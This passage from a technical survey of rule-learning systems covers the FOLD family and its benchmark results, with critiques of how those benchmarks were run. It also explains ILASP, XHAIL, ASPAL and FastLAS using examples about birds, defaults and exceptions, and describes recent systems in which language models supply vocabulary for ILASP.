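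The faster learner can express less, because its data must now form a single table with one row per case. In the courtroom example, a defendant was an exception because the witness against her was a liar. FOLD-R++ could learn that exception only if the table already had a column for whether the witness against the defendant is a liar.

FOLD-R++ also starts looking for exceptions earlier, once the wrongly covered cases are few enough relative to the correctly covered ones. It also allows "is not" conditions in the default, which brings back FOIL's problem. If we put the four animals in a table, "is a bird", "is not a cat" and "is not a penguin" get identical scores, and the algorithm keeps whichever it tests first. If the column for cats comes before the others, it learns that everything except a cat flies, unless it is a penguin. With more varied animals the tie would disappear, as it did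 for FOIL, but FOLD-R++ no longer has a built-in bias towards defaults stated in positive terms.

FOLD-RM handles more than two classes. It picks the most common label among the remaining examples, learns one rule for that label, along with the rule's exceptions, removes the examples that the rule covers, and repeats. From three land mammals, a whale and a fish, it learned first that mammals live on land unless they are whales, then that fish live in water, and finally that whales do too.

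The order of these rules matters, as it does in FOIDL's lists, because a rule applies only if every earlier one has failed. FOLD-RM can rewrite the list so that each rule explicitly requires the earlier ones to have failed.

FOLD-SE aims at shorter programs. Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, replace information gain with a score based on Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a set is. Write $tp$ and $fp$ for the positive and negative examples that a condition covers, and $fn$ and $tn$ for the positive and negative ones that it leaves out. The formula they print is

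$$\frac{tp \times fp}{(tp+fp)^2} + \frac{tn \times fn}{(tn+fn)^2}$$

where lower values are better. The scores in their worked example don't fit this formula, however. They fit another one, in which $N$ is the number of examples and higher values are better:

$$-\frac{\sqrt{tp \times fp} + \sqrt{tn \times fn}}{N}$$

For example, the paper gives a score of −0.38 for a condition that covers three of seven positive examples and none of eight negative ones. The second formula produces that score, whereas the printed one produces 0.22. Anyone who reimplements FOLD-SE from the paper should probably try both formulas.

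When Wang and Gupta put the new score into FOLD-R++ and changed nothing else, the average number of rules over 18 datasets fell from 17.5 to 8.3, while the average accuracy stayed at 88%. The same score made almost no difference to ordinary decision trees, and Wang and Gupta do not explain why. FOLD-SE shortens programs further by discarding any rule that covers too few training examples.

*CON-FOLD* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2024) extends FOLD-RM by attaching a confidence value to each rule, so that a user can tell a rule that is nearly always right from one that is only usually right. It also uses confidence to decide which exceptions to prune.

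### Accuracy in 2017

Shakerin and colleagues provided the first evidence that learned exceptions improve predictions by comparing FOLD-R with Aleph on ten standard datasets. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the learner trains on nine tenths of the data, predicts the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has been tested. FOLD-R was more accurate on six datasets and less accurate on one, and the two systems tied at 100% on the other three.

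The largest gap between FOLD-R and Aleph was on Credit-j, a set of 125 credit decisions, where FOLD-R scored 81% and Aleph 53%. FOLD-R's program contained four rules with abnormality predicates, and according to Shakerin and colleagues, these rules covered positive examples that the program would otherwise have missed. The scores were nearly equal on Bridges (90% for FOLD-R and 89% for Aleph) and Ecoli (90% and 91%), where FOLD-R introduced no abnormality predicates.

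The comparison can't establish that exceptions caused the improvement, although the pattern is what we would expect if they did. FOLD-R also handles numbers directly, while Aleph, according to Shakerin and colleagues, does not. On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements in which every feature is a number, FOLD-R scored 95% and Aleph 86%, and good thresholds could explain that difference without any exceptions. A fairer test would have run FOLD-R with its exception step switched off. The choice of datasets also favored FOLD-R, since Shakerin and colleagues included some because Aleph did badly on them. FOLD-R's average lead over the ten datasets was five percentage points, but it falls to about two and a half without Credit-j.

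### Accuracy and rule counts since then

More recent tests compare the FOLD family with stronger methods, including RIPPER and XGBoost. RIPPER is a widely used rule learner from 1995. XGBoost combines many decision trees into one predictor, which is usually accurate but too large for a person to read. Wang and Gupta ran ten-fold cross-validation on 19 datasets with two classes each. The table gives the accuracy and average number of rules for some of these datasets.

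| Dataset | Cases | RIPPER | FOLD-R++ | FOLD-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,728 | 99%, 14 rules | 96%, 12 rules | 96%, 7 rules |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 100%, 8 rules | 100%, 8 rules | 100%, 6 rules |
| EEG | 14,980 | 55%, 43 rules | 72%, 69 rules | 67%, 5 rules |
| Adult | 32,561 | 71%, 41 rules | 84%, 17 rules | 84%, 2 rules |
| Rain in Australia | 145,460 | 63%, 180 rules | 79%, 48 rules | 82%, 2.5 rules |
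| Average of all 19 | | 81%, 24 rules | 88%, 18 rules | 88%, 4 rules |

FOLD-SE usually matches the accuracy of FOLD-R++ with about a quarter of the rules, but some data have no short, accurate description. The clearest example is EEG, a set of brain recordings, where FOLD-SE's shorter program loses five points of accuracy and an ordinary decision tree that reached 85% had over 1,100 nodes.

The Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns at most $50,000 a year, shows how FOLD-SE can use fewer rules than FOLD-R++. In one run, FOLD-R++ learned three prediction rules and six abnormality rules. The first two prediction rules covered 3,428 and 1,999 test cases, while the six abnormality rules together applied to only two. One abnormality rule, for people under 37 in technical support with a particular range of schooling, matched nobody in the test data. FOLD-SE needed only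 two rules for the same task. The first predicts that an unmarried person earns at most $50,000 if their capital gains were no more than $6,849. The second predicts the same for a married person whose capital gains were no more than $5,013 and whose schooling is at level 12 or below on the dataset's scale.

There is no abnormality predicate left. The programs that Wang and Gupta print for Rain in Australia and Titanic survival also have none, though their program for Parkinson's disease still has exceptions at two levels. FOLD-SE does well on several of these benchmarks because it learns no exceptions, so its compactness on them is only weak evidence that it learns good ones.

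FOLD-SE and XGBoost both averaged 88% accuracy on 17 datasets, but FOLD-SE trained in 1.4 seconds on average and XGBoost took 78. XGBoost's setup probably inflates that gap. Wang and Gupta converted categories into separate yes-or-no columns for XGBoost, and on a credit card dataset with 30,000 rows and 24 columns this conversion needed about 39 gigabytes of memory. At eight bytes per entry, that is about 160,000 columns, which suggests that each distinct amount of money got its own column. Such a table is slow to process, and it loses the order of the amounts, such as 500 being less than 501.

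An earlier comparison by the same group has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues reported that FOLD-RM beat XGBoost by 91% to 29% on a dataset of dry beans and by 100% to 51% on one of weight-lifting exercises. When Wang and Gupta reran XGBoost on these datasets for the FOLD-SE paper, it scored 93% and 100%. FOLD-RM also had some clear failures. On a yeast dataset, it scored 8%, although always guessing the most common class would have scored 31%. This is probably because FOLD-RM stops when its rule for the most common remaining label covers nothing, leaving every remaining case without a class.

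### The 2025 comparisons

Murthy, Sebastian and colleagues, including Wang and Gupta, tested the two learners again in *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025). The table shows some of the results, with default and exception rules counted separately.

| Dataset | FOLD-R++ | FOLD-SE |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.1%, 5 + 8 rules, 3.0 s | 84.7%, 2 + 0 rules, 4.8 s |
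| Autism | 93.6%, 8 + 12 rules, 0.05 s | 84.4%, 8 + 6 rules, 0.08 s |
| Kidney | 97.5%, 5 + 0 rules, 0.02 s | 98.8%, 4 + 1 rules, 0.02 s |
| Loan | 80.8%, 13 + 29 rules, 0.8 s | 81.1%, 2 + 0 rules, 0.6 s |
| Sonar | 71.4%, 5 + 2 rules, 0.3 s | 88.1%, 3 + 3 rules, 0.4 s |

Over the 11 datasets for which Murthy and colleagues counted rules, FOLD-SE produced 56 rules and FOLD-R++ produced 130. FOLD-SE produced 25 exception rules and FOLD-R++ produced 65, and the loan data accounted for 29 of the 40-rule difference. Both algorithms averaged about 88% accuracy, but the differences on individual datasets are unreliable because each figure comes from a single run. The two sonar scores, for instance, correspond to 37 and 30 correct predictions out of 42. The running times are also unreliable because FOLD-R++ ran on a laptop and FOLD-SE on a web server. FOLD-SE was slower on eight of ten datasets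 in these tests, but in Wang and Gupta's tests on a single computer it took about half as long as FOLD-R++ on average.

Murthy and colleagues also compared FOLD-SE with XGBoost on seven other datasets, most of them with more than two classes. FOLD-SE scored between 99% and 100% on all seven, with 6 to 18 rules, and XGBoost averaged about eight points lower. These results are hard to believe. FOLD-SE scored 100% on a dataset of glass fragments, where Wang and colleagues had reported 63% for both FOLD-RM and RIPPER, and 99% on dry beans, where Wang and Gupta had reported 90% for FOLD-SE itself.

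A probable cause is that Murthy and colleagues added an ID column to the files before uploading them to the FOLD-SE website. Files like these often group the cases by class, so if the software treated the ID as a feature, a few thresholds on the row number would recover the classes. The times in this comparison are a poor guide too, because XGBoost's include a search over many settings. On dry beans, that search took about 21 minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a single FOLD-SE run. Wang and Gupta's earlier test with several classes is a better guide. FOLD-SE averaged 94% and XGBoost 93% on eight datasets, but without Ecoli, where XGBoost did unusually badly, XGBoost was ahead by about two points.

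Independent tests are rare, partly because, as McGinness and Baumgartner note, the code for FOLD-SE wasn't public. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, used the older FOLD-R++, whose code is available. They compared it with four standard classifiers on five medical datasets, each split at random ten times into 80% training and 20% test data. On four of the five, FOLD-R++ was somewhat less accurate than the best of the other methods:

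| Dataset | FOLD-R++ | Best standard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 74% | 81% (neural network) |
| Autism | 93% | 98% (neural network) |
| Breast cancer | 94% | 96% (random forest) |
| Ecoli | 95% | 96% (random forest) |

On the fifth dataset, chronic kidney disease, FOLD-R++ scored only 62%, although Wang and colleagues had reported 99%. In the standard version of this dataset, 250 of the 400 patients have the disease, so a program that diagnosed everyone as ill would score 62.5%. The problem therefore seems to have arisen after the learning. Wielinga and Heyninck translated the rules for a solver that accepts only whole numbers, so they multiplied all values by ten. One of the features, the specific gravity of urine, varies only between about 1.005 and 1.025, so this translation would have erased the differences between patients.

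In tests on ordinary tabular data, FOLD-style programs often come within a few points of the accuracy of much less readable methods, and they are short enough for a person to check. The tests measure only how many predictions are correct, so they don't show whether the learned exceptions are the right ones.

### What greedy search gives up

All these learners are greedy. They add the condition that looks best at the moment and never reconsider it. This makes them fast, but Shakerin and colleagues acknowledge that the search isn't guaranteed to find the best program.

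A lamp with two switches shows how the search can fail. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. There are four possible settings, and the lamp is on in two of them. If FOLD adds the condition "switch 1 is up", two settings remain, one with the lamp on and one with it off, so the proportion hasn't changed and the gain is zero. The same holds for switch 2. FOLD concludes that there is no pattern and lists the two settings by name. Yet it could have written a correct program:

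```
on(X)  :- up1(X), not ab0(X).     ab0(X) :- up2(X).
on(X)  :- up2(X), not ab1(X).     ab1(X) :- up1(X).
```

FOLD never finds this program because the first step toward it brings no immediate benefit. FOLD-R++ solves this puzzle because it accepts the best-scoring condition even when that condition gains nothing. It is still greedy, though, and could fail on a harder puzzle of the same kind.

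Greedy choices can also make the rules unstable. If two conditions have almost the same score, a few different training cases can change which one comes first, and every later condition and exception depends on that choice. Wielinga and Heyninck found that FOLD-R++ learned different programs from different random splits of the same data. FOLD-SE appears to be steadier, since Wang and Gupta got nearly the same two rules in all ten runs on the Adult dataset, with small changes in the thresholds. Unstable rules should concern anyone who hopes to read the exceptions as facts about the world, though they may not matter to someone who only wants predictions.

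### Why there is only one answer set

FOLD-style learners produce stratified programs, meaning that the predicates can be arranged in layers so that each `not` refers only to a lower layer. In the bird program, `ab0` is in the bottom layer and `fly` is above it. The layers arise because FOLD gives every exception a new predicate, and the rules for that predicate never refer back to the default.

A stratified program has exactly one answer set because we can work it out layer by layer from the lowest, so each `not` refers to something already settled. The program for the tossed coin, in which heads and tails each depend on the other's absence, has no such layers, so none of the learners from FOLD to FOLD-SE can produce it. They also cannot learn LELP's pair of parallel defaults for a Republican Quaker. The original FOLD, like a cautious ABA learner, can separate two otherwise identical Republican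 Quakers only by name, and FOLD-R++ must give both the same answer.

Wang and colleagues restricted the learner to stratified programs so that they could build a small, fast interpreter into it. Speed matters because a greedy learner has to check what its current program implies after every new condition, which can mean thousands of checks in one run. Without the restriction, each check would need a full answer set solver, which they expected to be far slower, so they left other programs to future work.

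## How does ILASP find defaults and exceptions in one search?

ILASP chooses a default and its exceptions together by comparing whole programs. From a finite list of permitted rules, it picks the shortest combination that fits the examples. FOLD, by contrast, chooses a default first, then looks for exceptions to it, and never goes back to change the default. ILASP's search relies on a full answer set solver, which the designers of the FOLD family avoided because they expected it to be slow. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, by Law, Russo and Broda at Imperial College London, presented the first version of ILASP in 2014.

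### Learning from answer sets

An ILASP task has the usual background knowledge and hypothesis space, but each example is a partial description of an answer set. In most ILP systems, an example is a single fact, such as that Tweety flies. An ILASP example consists of inclusions (facts the answer set must contain), exclusions (facts it must not contain) and a context, which is a small program that applies only to that example. The context can describe the circumstances of a particular animal, patient or customer.

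Let $B$ be the background knowledge, $H$ a hypothesis and $C$ the context of an example. The hypothesis accepts the example if at least one answer set $A$ of the combined program fits the description:

$$A \in AS(B \cup H \cup C), \qquad inc \subseteq A, \qquad exc \cap A = \emptyset$$

A hypothesis solves the task if it accepts every positive example and no negative example. ILASP returns a solution with the fewest literals, which are the conditions and conclusions in its rules, negated or not. The user can also attach a penalty to an example, which lets ILASP leave it unexplained by incurring the penalty.

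### A small task in full

Suppose the background knowledge is only that penguins are birds, and there are two examples, one for Tweety and one for Polly:

```
bird(X) :- penguin(X).

#pos(e1, {fly(tweety)}, {}, {bird(tweety).}).
#pos(e2, {}, {fly(polly)}, {penguin(polly).}).

#modeh(fly(var(animal))).
#modeb(bird(var(animal))).
#modeb(penguin(var(animal))).
#maxv(1).
```

Both examples are positive in ILASP's sense, although Polly doesn't fly. Her example requires an answer set in which she is a penguin and `fly(polly)` is absent. The last four lines are mode declarations, which define the hypothesis space. `#modeh` allows a predicate in the head of a rule, `#modeb` allows one in the body with or without `not`, and `#maxv(1)` limits each rule to one variable.

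These declarations generate ten rules. The number before each is its length:

```
1 ~ :- bird(V1).
1 ~ :- penguin(V1).
2 ~ :- bird(V1), penguin(V1).
2 ~ :- bird(V1), not penguin(V1).
2 ~ :- penguin(V1), not bird(V1).
2 ~ fly(V1) :- bird(V1).
2 ~ fly(V1) :- penguin(V1).
3 ~ fly(V1) :- bird(V1), penguin(V1).
3 ~ fly(V1) :- bird(V1), not penguin(V1).
3 ~ fly(V1) :- penguin(V1), not bird(V1).
```

A rule without a head is a constraint. It eliminates every answer set in which its body holds, so `:- penguin(V1)` means there can be no penguins. Every variable in a rule must appear in a condition without `not`, so no body consists of `not penguin(V1)` alone. FOIL's rule that anything flies unless it is a cat or a penguin breaks this requirement, so ILASP could not learn it in that form. The rule would need a positive condition such as `animal(V1)`, which would also stop it from implying that rocks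 fly.

A hypothesis is any subset of the ten rules, so there are 1,024 of them. The shortest candidates that include a rule for `fly` do as follows:

| Length | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `fly(V1) :- bird(V1).` | Polly flies too |
| 2 | `fly(V1) :- penguin(V1).` | Tweety doesn't fly |
| 3 | `fly(V1) :- bird(V1).` with `:- penguin(V1).` | Polly's example has no answer set |
| 3 | `fly(V1) :- bird(V1), penguin(V1).` | Tweety doesn't fly |
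| 3 | `fly(V1) :- penguin(V1), not bird(V1).` | Tweety doesn't fly |
| 3 | `fly(V1) :- bird(V1), not penguin(V1).` | Fits both examples |

All other programs of length three or less fail on Tweety, so the default with its exception is the unique shortest solution. ILASP finds it without first adopting the rule "birds fly".

The result depends on how the examples and mode declarations are written, and both are easy to get wrong. If Polly's example were a negative one, requiring only that no answer set contain `fly(polly)`, the program in the third row would also fit. It rules out penguins, which leaves no answer set in which Polly could fly, and it is as short as the right answer. If the mode declarations let a rule name an individual, ILASP would choose the fact `fly(tweety)` over the default, because the fact has length one. With four or more fliers, a list of such facts would be longer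 than the default, so ILASP would choose the default.

### Some answer sets or all of them

So far each program has had at most one answer set per example, so it didn't matter whether a conclusion had to hold in some answer sets or in all of them. The distinction matters once the hypothesis space includes choice rules. The choice rule `0 { fly(X) } 1 :- bird(X)` means that any bird may or may not fly, and it produces a separate answer set for each possibility. It covers both examples above, because Tweety flies in one answer set of his example and Polly does not fly in one answer set of hers.

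In *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda use such a space of four rules to compare cautious and brave induction, which also distinguish the versions of ABA Learning. Cautious induction requires the examples to hold in every answer set, so it accepts only the default with its exception. Brave induction requires just one answer set that fits the examples, so it also accepts two choice rules, under which a sparrow may or may not fly.

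Being cautious is too strict in other cases. Nothing about how a tossed coin lands is true in every answer set, so a cautious learner can't use any observation of it. The same goes for Republican Quakers, if we want the program to leave their pacifism open while still drawing a firm conclusion about everyone else. ILASP can make both demands in one task:

```
#pos(n1, {pacifist(nixon)}, {hawk(nixon)},
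     {quaker(nixon). republican(nixon).}).
#pos(n2, {hawk(nixon)}, {pacifist(nixon)},
     {quaker(nixon). republican(nixon).}).
#neg(q, {}, {pacifist(ann)}, {quaker(ann).}).
#neg(r, {}, {hawk(bob)}, {republican(bob).}).
```

The positive examples each need one answer set, and they can have different ones. The example for Ann rules out any answer set in which she is a Quaker and not a pacifist, and the one for Bob does the same for Republicans and hawks. If all four predicates may appear in bodies, and `pacifist` and `hawk` in heads, the shortest solution is a pair of defaults that block each other:

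```
pacifist(X) :- quaker(X), not hawk(X).
hawk(X)     :- republican(X), not pacifist(X).
```

In ILASP, such a pair follows from the general definition, while LELP needed a special policy for close numbers to produce one and FOLD can't produce one at all. A negative example by itself is satisfied when there are no answer sets, as in the penguin example, so a user who wants a conclusion to hold in every answer set should normally add a positive example to ensure that at least one answer set exists.

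### Who supplies `ab`?

ILASP learned the exception for penguins without an abnormality predicate. It can use `ab` only if the user declares it, for instance by adding these lines to the bird task:

```
#modeh(ab(var(animal))).
#modeb(ab(var(animal))).
```

The user doesn't have to define `ab` or provide examples of abnormal animals, because ILASP learns the definition from the examples about flying. But the user must know in advance that such a predicate might be useful and how many arguments it takes. Law calls this kind of declaration prescriptive predicate invention, and Cropper and Dumančić object that it "rather defeats the point". ILASP's *Metarules* manual page describes an experimental alternative based on rule templates, but the user still lists each "invented" predicate by name with its number of arguments.

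A learner could invent predicates by itself. *Inspire*, the system in *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017), tries different numbers and types of arguments for new predicates, up to a maximum number of predicates, and adds a penalty for each one it uses. Trying these predicates enlarges the search. FOLD avoids this by introducing a new predicate only when it has exceptions to describe, and by applying that predicate to the same individual as the default.

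ILASP often leaves out `ab` even when the user declares it, because the program is shorter without it. In the bird task, a default with `not ab(X)` and a separate rule for penguins has five literals, whereas a single rule with `not penguin(X)` has three. With $k$ kinds of flightless birds, the version with `ab` has $3 + 2k$ literals and the plain rule has $2 + k$, so adding more kinds widens the gap. `ab` can shorten the program when exceptions are combinations of conditions. Suppose a bird can't fly if it is both wet and cold, or both old and injured. The program needs three rules and nine literals with `ab`, compared with four rules and 16 literals without it, because it then needs one rule for each way of escaping both combinations.

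McCarthy used `ab` to make later exceptions easy to add, but program length measures only how compactly the rules cover the present examples. A user who wants the default in McCarthy's form can put `fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X)` in the background knowledge and have ILASP learn only the rules for `ab`.

### XHAIL and ASPAL

Two earlier systems, XHAIL and ASPAL, used answer set solvers to learn rules with negation as failure. XHAIL, published by Oliver Ray in 2009, works in three phases. In an example that Law and colleagues take from Ray, birds a, b and c fly and the penguin d doesn't. XHAIL first looks for a smallest set of facts that would explain the examples, here that a, b and c fly. It then collects every condition true of these birds that the mode declarations allow, here that none of them is a penguin, and forms the most specific general rule, "a bird flies if it is not a penguin".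 Finally, it deletes any unnecessary conditions, but it keeps "not a penguin" because without it the rule would imply that d flies.

In its first phase, XHAIL chooses the smallest set of explanatory facts that leads to a solution. A larger set sometimes leads to a shorter program, so XHAIL can miss the best solution, as Law and colleagues point out.

ASPAL, from 2011, searches all the permitted rules at once. It attaches a switch to each candidate rule and lets the solver decide which switches to turn on. Reduced to two candidate rules, the bird task looks like this:

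```
bird(tweety).   penguin(polly).   bird(X) :- penguin(X).
fly(X) :- bird(X), rule(1).
fly(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X), rule(2).
0 { rule(1); rule(2) } 2.
goal :- fly(tweety), not fly(polly).
:- not goal.
```

This is a meta-level program, meaning that its answer sets represent other programs. The goal fails with both switches off, because Tweety doesn't fly, and with `rule(1)` on, because Polly does. Only `rule(2)` on its own reaches the goal. If several combinations work, ASPAL has the solver minimise the total length, which guarantees a shortest solution.

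Both systems are brave. Each answer set of the meta-level program contains one choice of rules and one answer set of the program they form. That is enough to check that some answer set fits, but checking that none contains an unwanted conclusion requires considering all of them. Brave learners also gain nothing from learning constraints. A constraint can only remove answer sets, so if a program with a constraint has an answer set that fits, the program without the constraint has it too and is shorter.

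### From ILASP1 to ILASP4

ILASP also gives the solver a meta-level program, but it calls the solver repeatedly and adds information about programs that have failed. ILASP1 goes through the possible program lengths in order. At each length, it finds every program that covers the positive examples but accepts a negative one. It excludes these programs one at a time, though there can be a great many, and looks for a solution among the rest. ILASP2 takes a single failing program, extracts the reason it accepts a negative example, and excludes all programs that fail for the same reason.

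Both versions put every example into the meta-level program, which makes them slow on large datasets. ILASP2i exploits the fact that many examples are alike. It keeps a small set of relevant examples, finds the shortest program for those, and then checks that program against the full data. If some example fails, ILASP2i adds it to the set and starts again. The bird task needs three rounds:

1. The empty program fails on Tweety, so his example becomes relevant.
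2. The shortest program for Tweety is "birds fly". It fails on Polly, so her example becomes relevant too.
3. The shortest program for both is "birds fly unless they are penguins". No example fails, and the search ends.

ILASP2i would not need any more rounds if there were a thousand more sparrows and penguins. Its procedure resembles that of FOLD, which learns the default first and adds an exception when it meets a counterexample. But ILASP2i learns a completely new program in each round, so it could have dropped "birds fly" if that rule had proved a poor start once Polly was added. It also has to recheck old examples, because with negation as failure a new rule can undo a correct conclusion from an earlier round. Law and colleagues found ILASP2i up to a hundred times faster than ILASP2 with 500 examples.

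The method works less well when examples have penalties. ILASP2i can then ignore a single relevant penguin and pay for it, and it may have to collect many similar penguins before an exception becomes cheaper than their combined penalties. ILASP3 deals with this by translating a relevant example into conditions on the program. In the space of ten rules, these are the conditions:

- For Tweety, the program must contain `fly(V1) :- bird(V1)` or `fly(V1) :- bird(V1), not penguin(V1)`. It must not contain the constraint `:- bird(V1)` or the constraint `:- bird(V1), not penguin(V1)`.
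- For Polly, the program must not contain any rule or constraint whose body is `bird(V1)`, `penguin(V1)` or both together.

Polly's conditions exclude "birds fly", so only the default with its exception can satisfy Tweety's conditions as well. ILASP3 also checks which other examples depend on the same conditions. A program that violates Polly's conditions fails on all the other penguins too, so ILASP3 can count all their penalties at once.

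*Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2021) calls this general method conflict-driven, after a technique from logic solvers. The learner proposes a program, finds an example that conflicts with it, derives a condition that rules out a class of programs, and repeats. ILASP3's conditions are exact, meaning that a program covers the example if and only if it satisfies them, but they can become huge when the hypothesis space is large. ILASP4 uses conditions that are necessary but may not be sufficient. For Tweety, it might record only that the program needs one of the two rules for `fly`. It may then have to return to the same example later, but each round takes much less computation, and in Law's tests on synthetic tasks ILASP4 was often significantly faster than ILASP3.

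### The guarantee and its price

Every version of ILASP returns a shortest solution if one exists and the computer has enough time and memory. ILASP can therefore solve the puzzle of the lamp with two switches, which FOLD could not solve. If the mode declarations allow only variables, ILASP finds the two rules together, even though neither switch is informative by itself. This guarantee also means that when ILASP reports that a task has no solution, the permitted rules can't account for the examples, whereas a list of names from FOLD may only mean that its greedy search missed a pattern.

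However, the guarantee holds only within the hypothesis space. If that space has no predicate for dropped spoons, ILASP finds the shortest program that doesn't mention them.

Guaranteeing the shortest program is computationally hard. Law and colleagues give the following results for tasks without variables:

| Question | Brave induction | ILASP's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given program solve the task? | NP-complete | DP-complete |
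| Does the task have any solution? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Is a given program a shortest solution? | DP-complete | $\Pi_2^P$-complete |

For a problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one may take very long. A problem in DP is to decide whether one NP problem has a solution and another has none. Checking a program in ILASP is a DP problem because each positive example needs an answer set that fits it, and no answer set may fit a negative example. The classes $\Sigma_2^P$ and $\Pi_2^P$ are on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where one search contains another. To establish that a task has a solution, the learner must find a program and then search its answer sets to confirm that none is forbidden.

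Cautious induction has the same complexity as ILASP's framework on all three questions, so combining it with brave induction does not raise the complexity. Law and colleagues proved that penalties don't change the first two results either. These are worst-case results, and tasks in practice are often much easier. Still, the contrast with FOLD-RM is large, because FOLD-RM runs in polynomial time.

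The size of the hypothesis space is often the first obstacle, because every version of ILASP writes the space out in full before it starts to search. With one variable and $n$ one-place predicates, a rule can contain each predicate, its negation or neither, and at least one condition must be positive, so there are $3^n - 2^n$ possible bodies. Two predicates give the five bodies in the bird task, but ten give 58,025, and each can appear with or without a head. Relations between individuals and choice rules enlarge the space further. In an example on ILASP's *Mode Declarations* manual page, only four declarations and at most two variables produce 52 rules, and therefore about 4.5 quadrillion programs.

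Users can limit the number of variables, restrict how often a predicate appears in a rule, or forbid its negation. ILASP also caps the total length of a program at 15 unless the user changes it, which would leave room for a default rule with `ab` and six simple exceptions. Each limit speeds up the search but may exclude the correct program.

### What FastLAS gives up for speed

FastLAS, which Law and colleagues introduced in 2020, never writes out the hypothesis space. For each example, it builds a small set of candidate rules, chosen so that at least one best solution remains possible. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) compares FastLAS with ILASP on a task with the head `flies` and the conditions `winged` and `penguin`. ILASP lists ten candidate rules, while FastLAS, given one example, keeps one.

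The tutorial covers version 2.2.0 and includes a small default about cycling to work. On one day it is dry and somebody cycles, and on another it rains and they don't. The mode declarations allow `cycle` in a rule's head and `rain` in its body, with or without `not`. FastLAS returns `cycle :- not rain`.

In FastLAS, the user also defines how programs are scored, and lower scores are better. In this task, each head and each condition adds one point, so the best program is the shortest one that covers the examples. Users can choose other scoring rules, which ILASP doesn't allow. If they set none, every program that covers the examples scores zero, and FastLAS may return any of them.

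FastLAS can handle tens of thousands of examples because it solves a narrower problem. The first version could not learn recursive rules or invent predicates, and the examples had to be about the predicate it was learning. Version 2.2.0 has a second, slower algorithm that can learn predicates the examples don't mention, which learning exceptions can require. For example, if the background knowledge contains the default with `not ab(X)` and the examples only record which birds fly, the learner has to find rules for `ab` without any examples of it. According to D'Asaro, recursion, choice rules and preferences are still reasons to use ILASP, and FastLAS accepts choice rules and constraints only as background knowledge.

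### Choices, constraints and ranked preferences

FOLD's programs classify cases, while ILASP can also learn programs that describe a set of permissible options and rank them. Law and colleagues illustrate this with a four-by-four Sudoku. A choice rule gives every cell exactly one number from 1 to 4, and three constraints forbid the same number twice in a row, column or block. Each answer set is then a correctly filled grid. Because the value of any one cell varies from grid to grid, neither brave nor cautious induction can learn these rules. ILASP can learn them from whole or partial grids, using correct grids as positive examples and incorrect grids as negative ones.

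A constraint of this kind is absolute, but ILASP can also learn weak constraints, which a solution may violate at a price. Each has a priority level, and a higher level always takes precedence over a lower one. Law and colleagues use the example of a traveller who most of all wants to avoid walking through areas with a crime rating above 4, then wants to take as few buses as possible, and finally wants to walk as little as possible. The weak constraint about buses is:

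```
:~ leg_mode(L, bus). [1@2, L]
```

The number after `@` is the priority level, and the one before it is the price, so each leg of the journey by bus costs 1 at level 2. Each dangerous walk costs 1 at level 3, and every walk costs its distance at level 1. For four journeys, the prices are:

| Journey | Dangerous walks | Buses | Walking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 500 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
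| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The traveller prefers them in the order shown. Journey C involves no walking, but that can't make up for its second bus. To learn such rules, ILASP needs ordering examples, which state that the traveller prefers one journey to another. An ordering example can also have a context, so the preference may be reversed when it rains. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses ILASP's ordering examples and weak constraints to explain neural networks that have learned preferences.

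Weak constraints are also a natural way to represent norms, because a norm can stay in force when someone breaks it. Under a default with an exception, the customer who fetches a new spoon has no duty to wait, whereas under two weak constraints the duty still counts but something more important outweighs it. The two programs may recommend the same action in every case so far, and then only a judgement about whether the customer did anything wrong could distinguish them.

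### Language models as suppliers of vocabulary

Several recent systems use a language model to write the facts and mode declarations that ILASP needs. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, LLM2LAS, which learns from short stories with questions. The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, translates each sentence into a logical fact and proposes the predicates that rules may use. An answer set solver then tries to answer the question. If the answer is wrong, the system turns the story, the question and the correct answer into an ILASP example, and ILASP learns new rules.

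In one story, John is carrying a football, walks to the park and drops it there. For stories about events, the researchers provide a default in advance, which is that whatever is true at one moment remains true at the next unless something ends it:

```
holdsAt(F,T+1) :- holdsAt(F,T), not terminatedAt(F,T), time(T).
```

ILASP learns what starts a state and what ends it, for example that dropping an object ends the state of carrying it. The predicate `terminatedAt` has the same role as `ab`, so here people supply the default and ILASP learns the exceptions.

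Borroto and colleagues tested the system on the 20 tasks of bAbI, a collection of computer-generated stories. It learned 15 of them without help, in 40 seconds on average, and answered every test question on those tasks correctly. Two more needed manual changes. For a counting task, the researchers wrote a rule that counts the objects a person is carrying, since ILASP can't effectively learn rules that count. For a task about relative positions, they reformulated the problem so that it no longer needed recursive rules, and the system reached 97.8% accuracy.

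The system did not solve the other three tasks. In one, people give objects to each other, which requires predicates with three arguments as well as a point in time, and ILASP could not finish listing the possible rules. The other two require common-sense facts that the stories leave out, such as that a person who receives a gift then has it. The language model probably encodes these facts, but the system uses it only to translate sentences and propose vocabulary. bAbI has a tiny vocabulary, with four people, six places and three objects per task, so these results are weak evidence of how the system would perform on ordinary text.

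*Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) goes further by using a language model to design the whole vocabulary and the restrictions on how rules may combine it. This could help with the missing predicate for dropped spoons. A solver like ILASP would still be guaranteed to find the shortest program in the resulting space, but the language model might choose a poor space.

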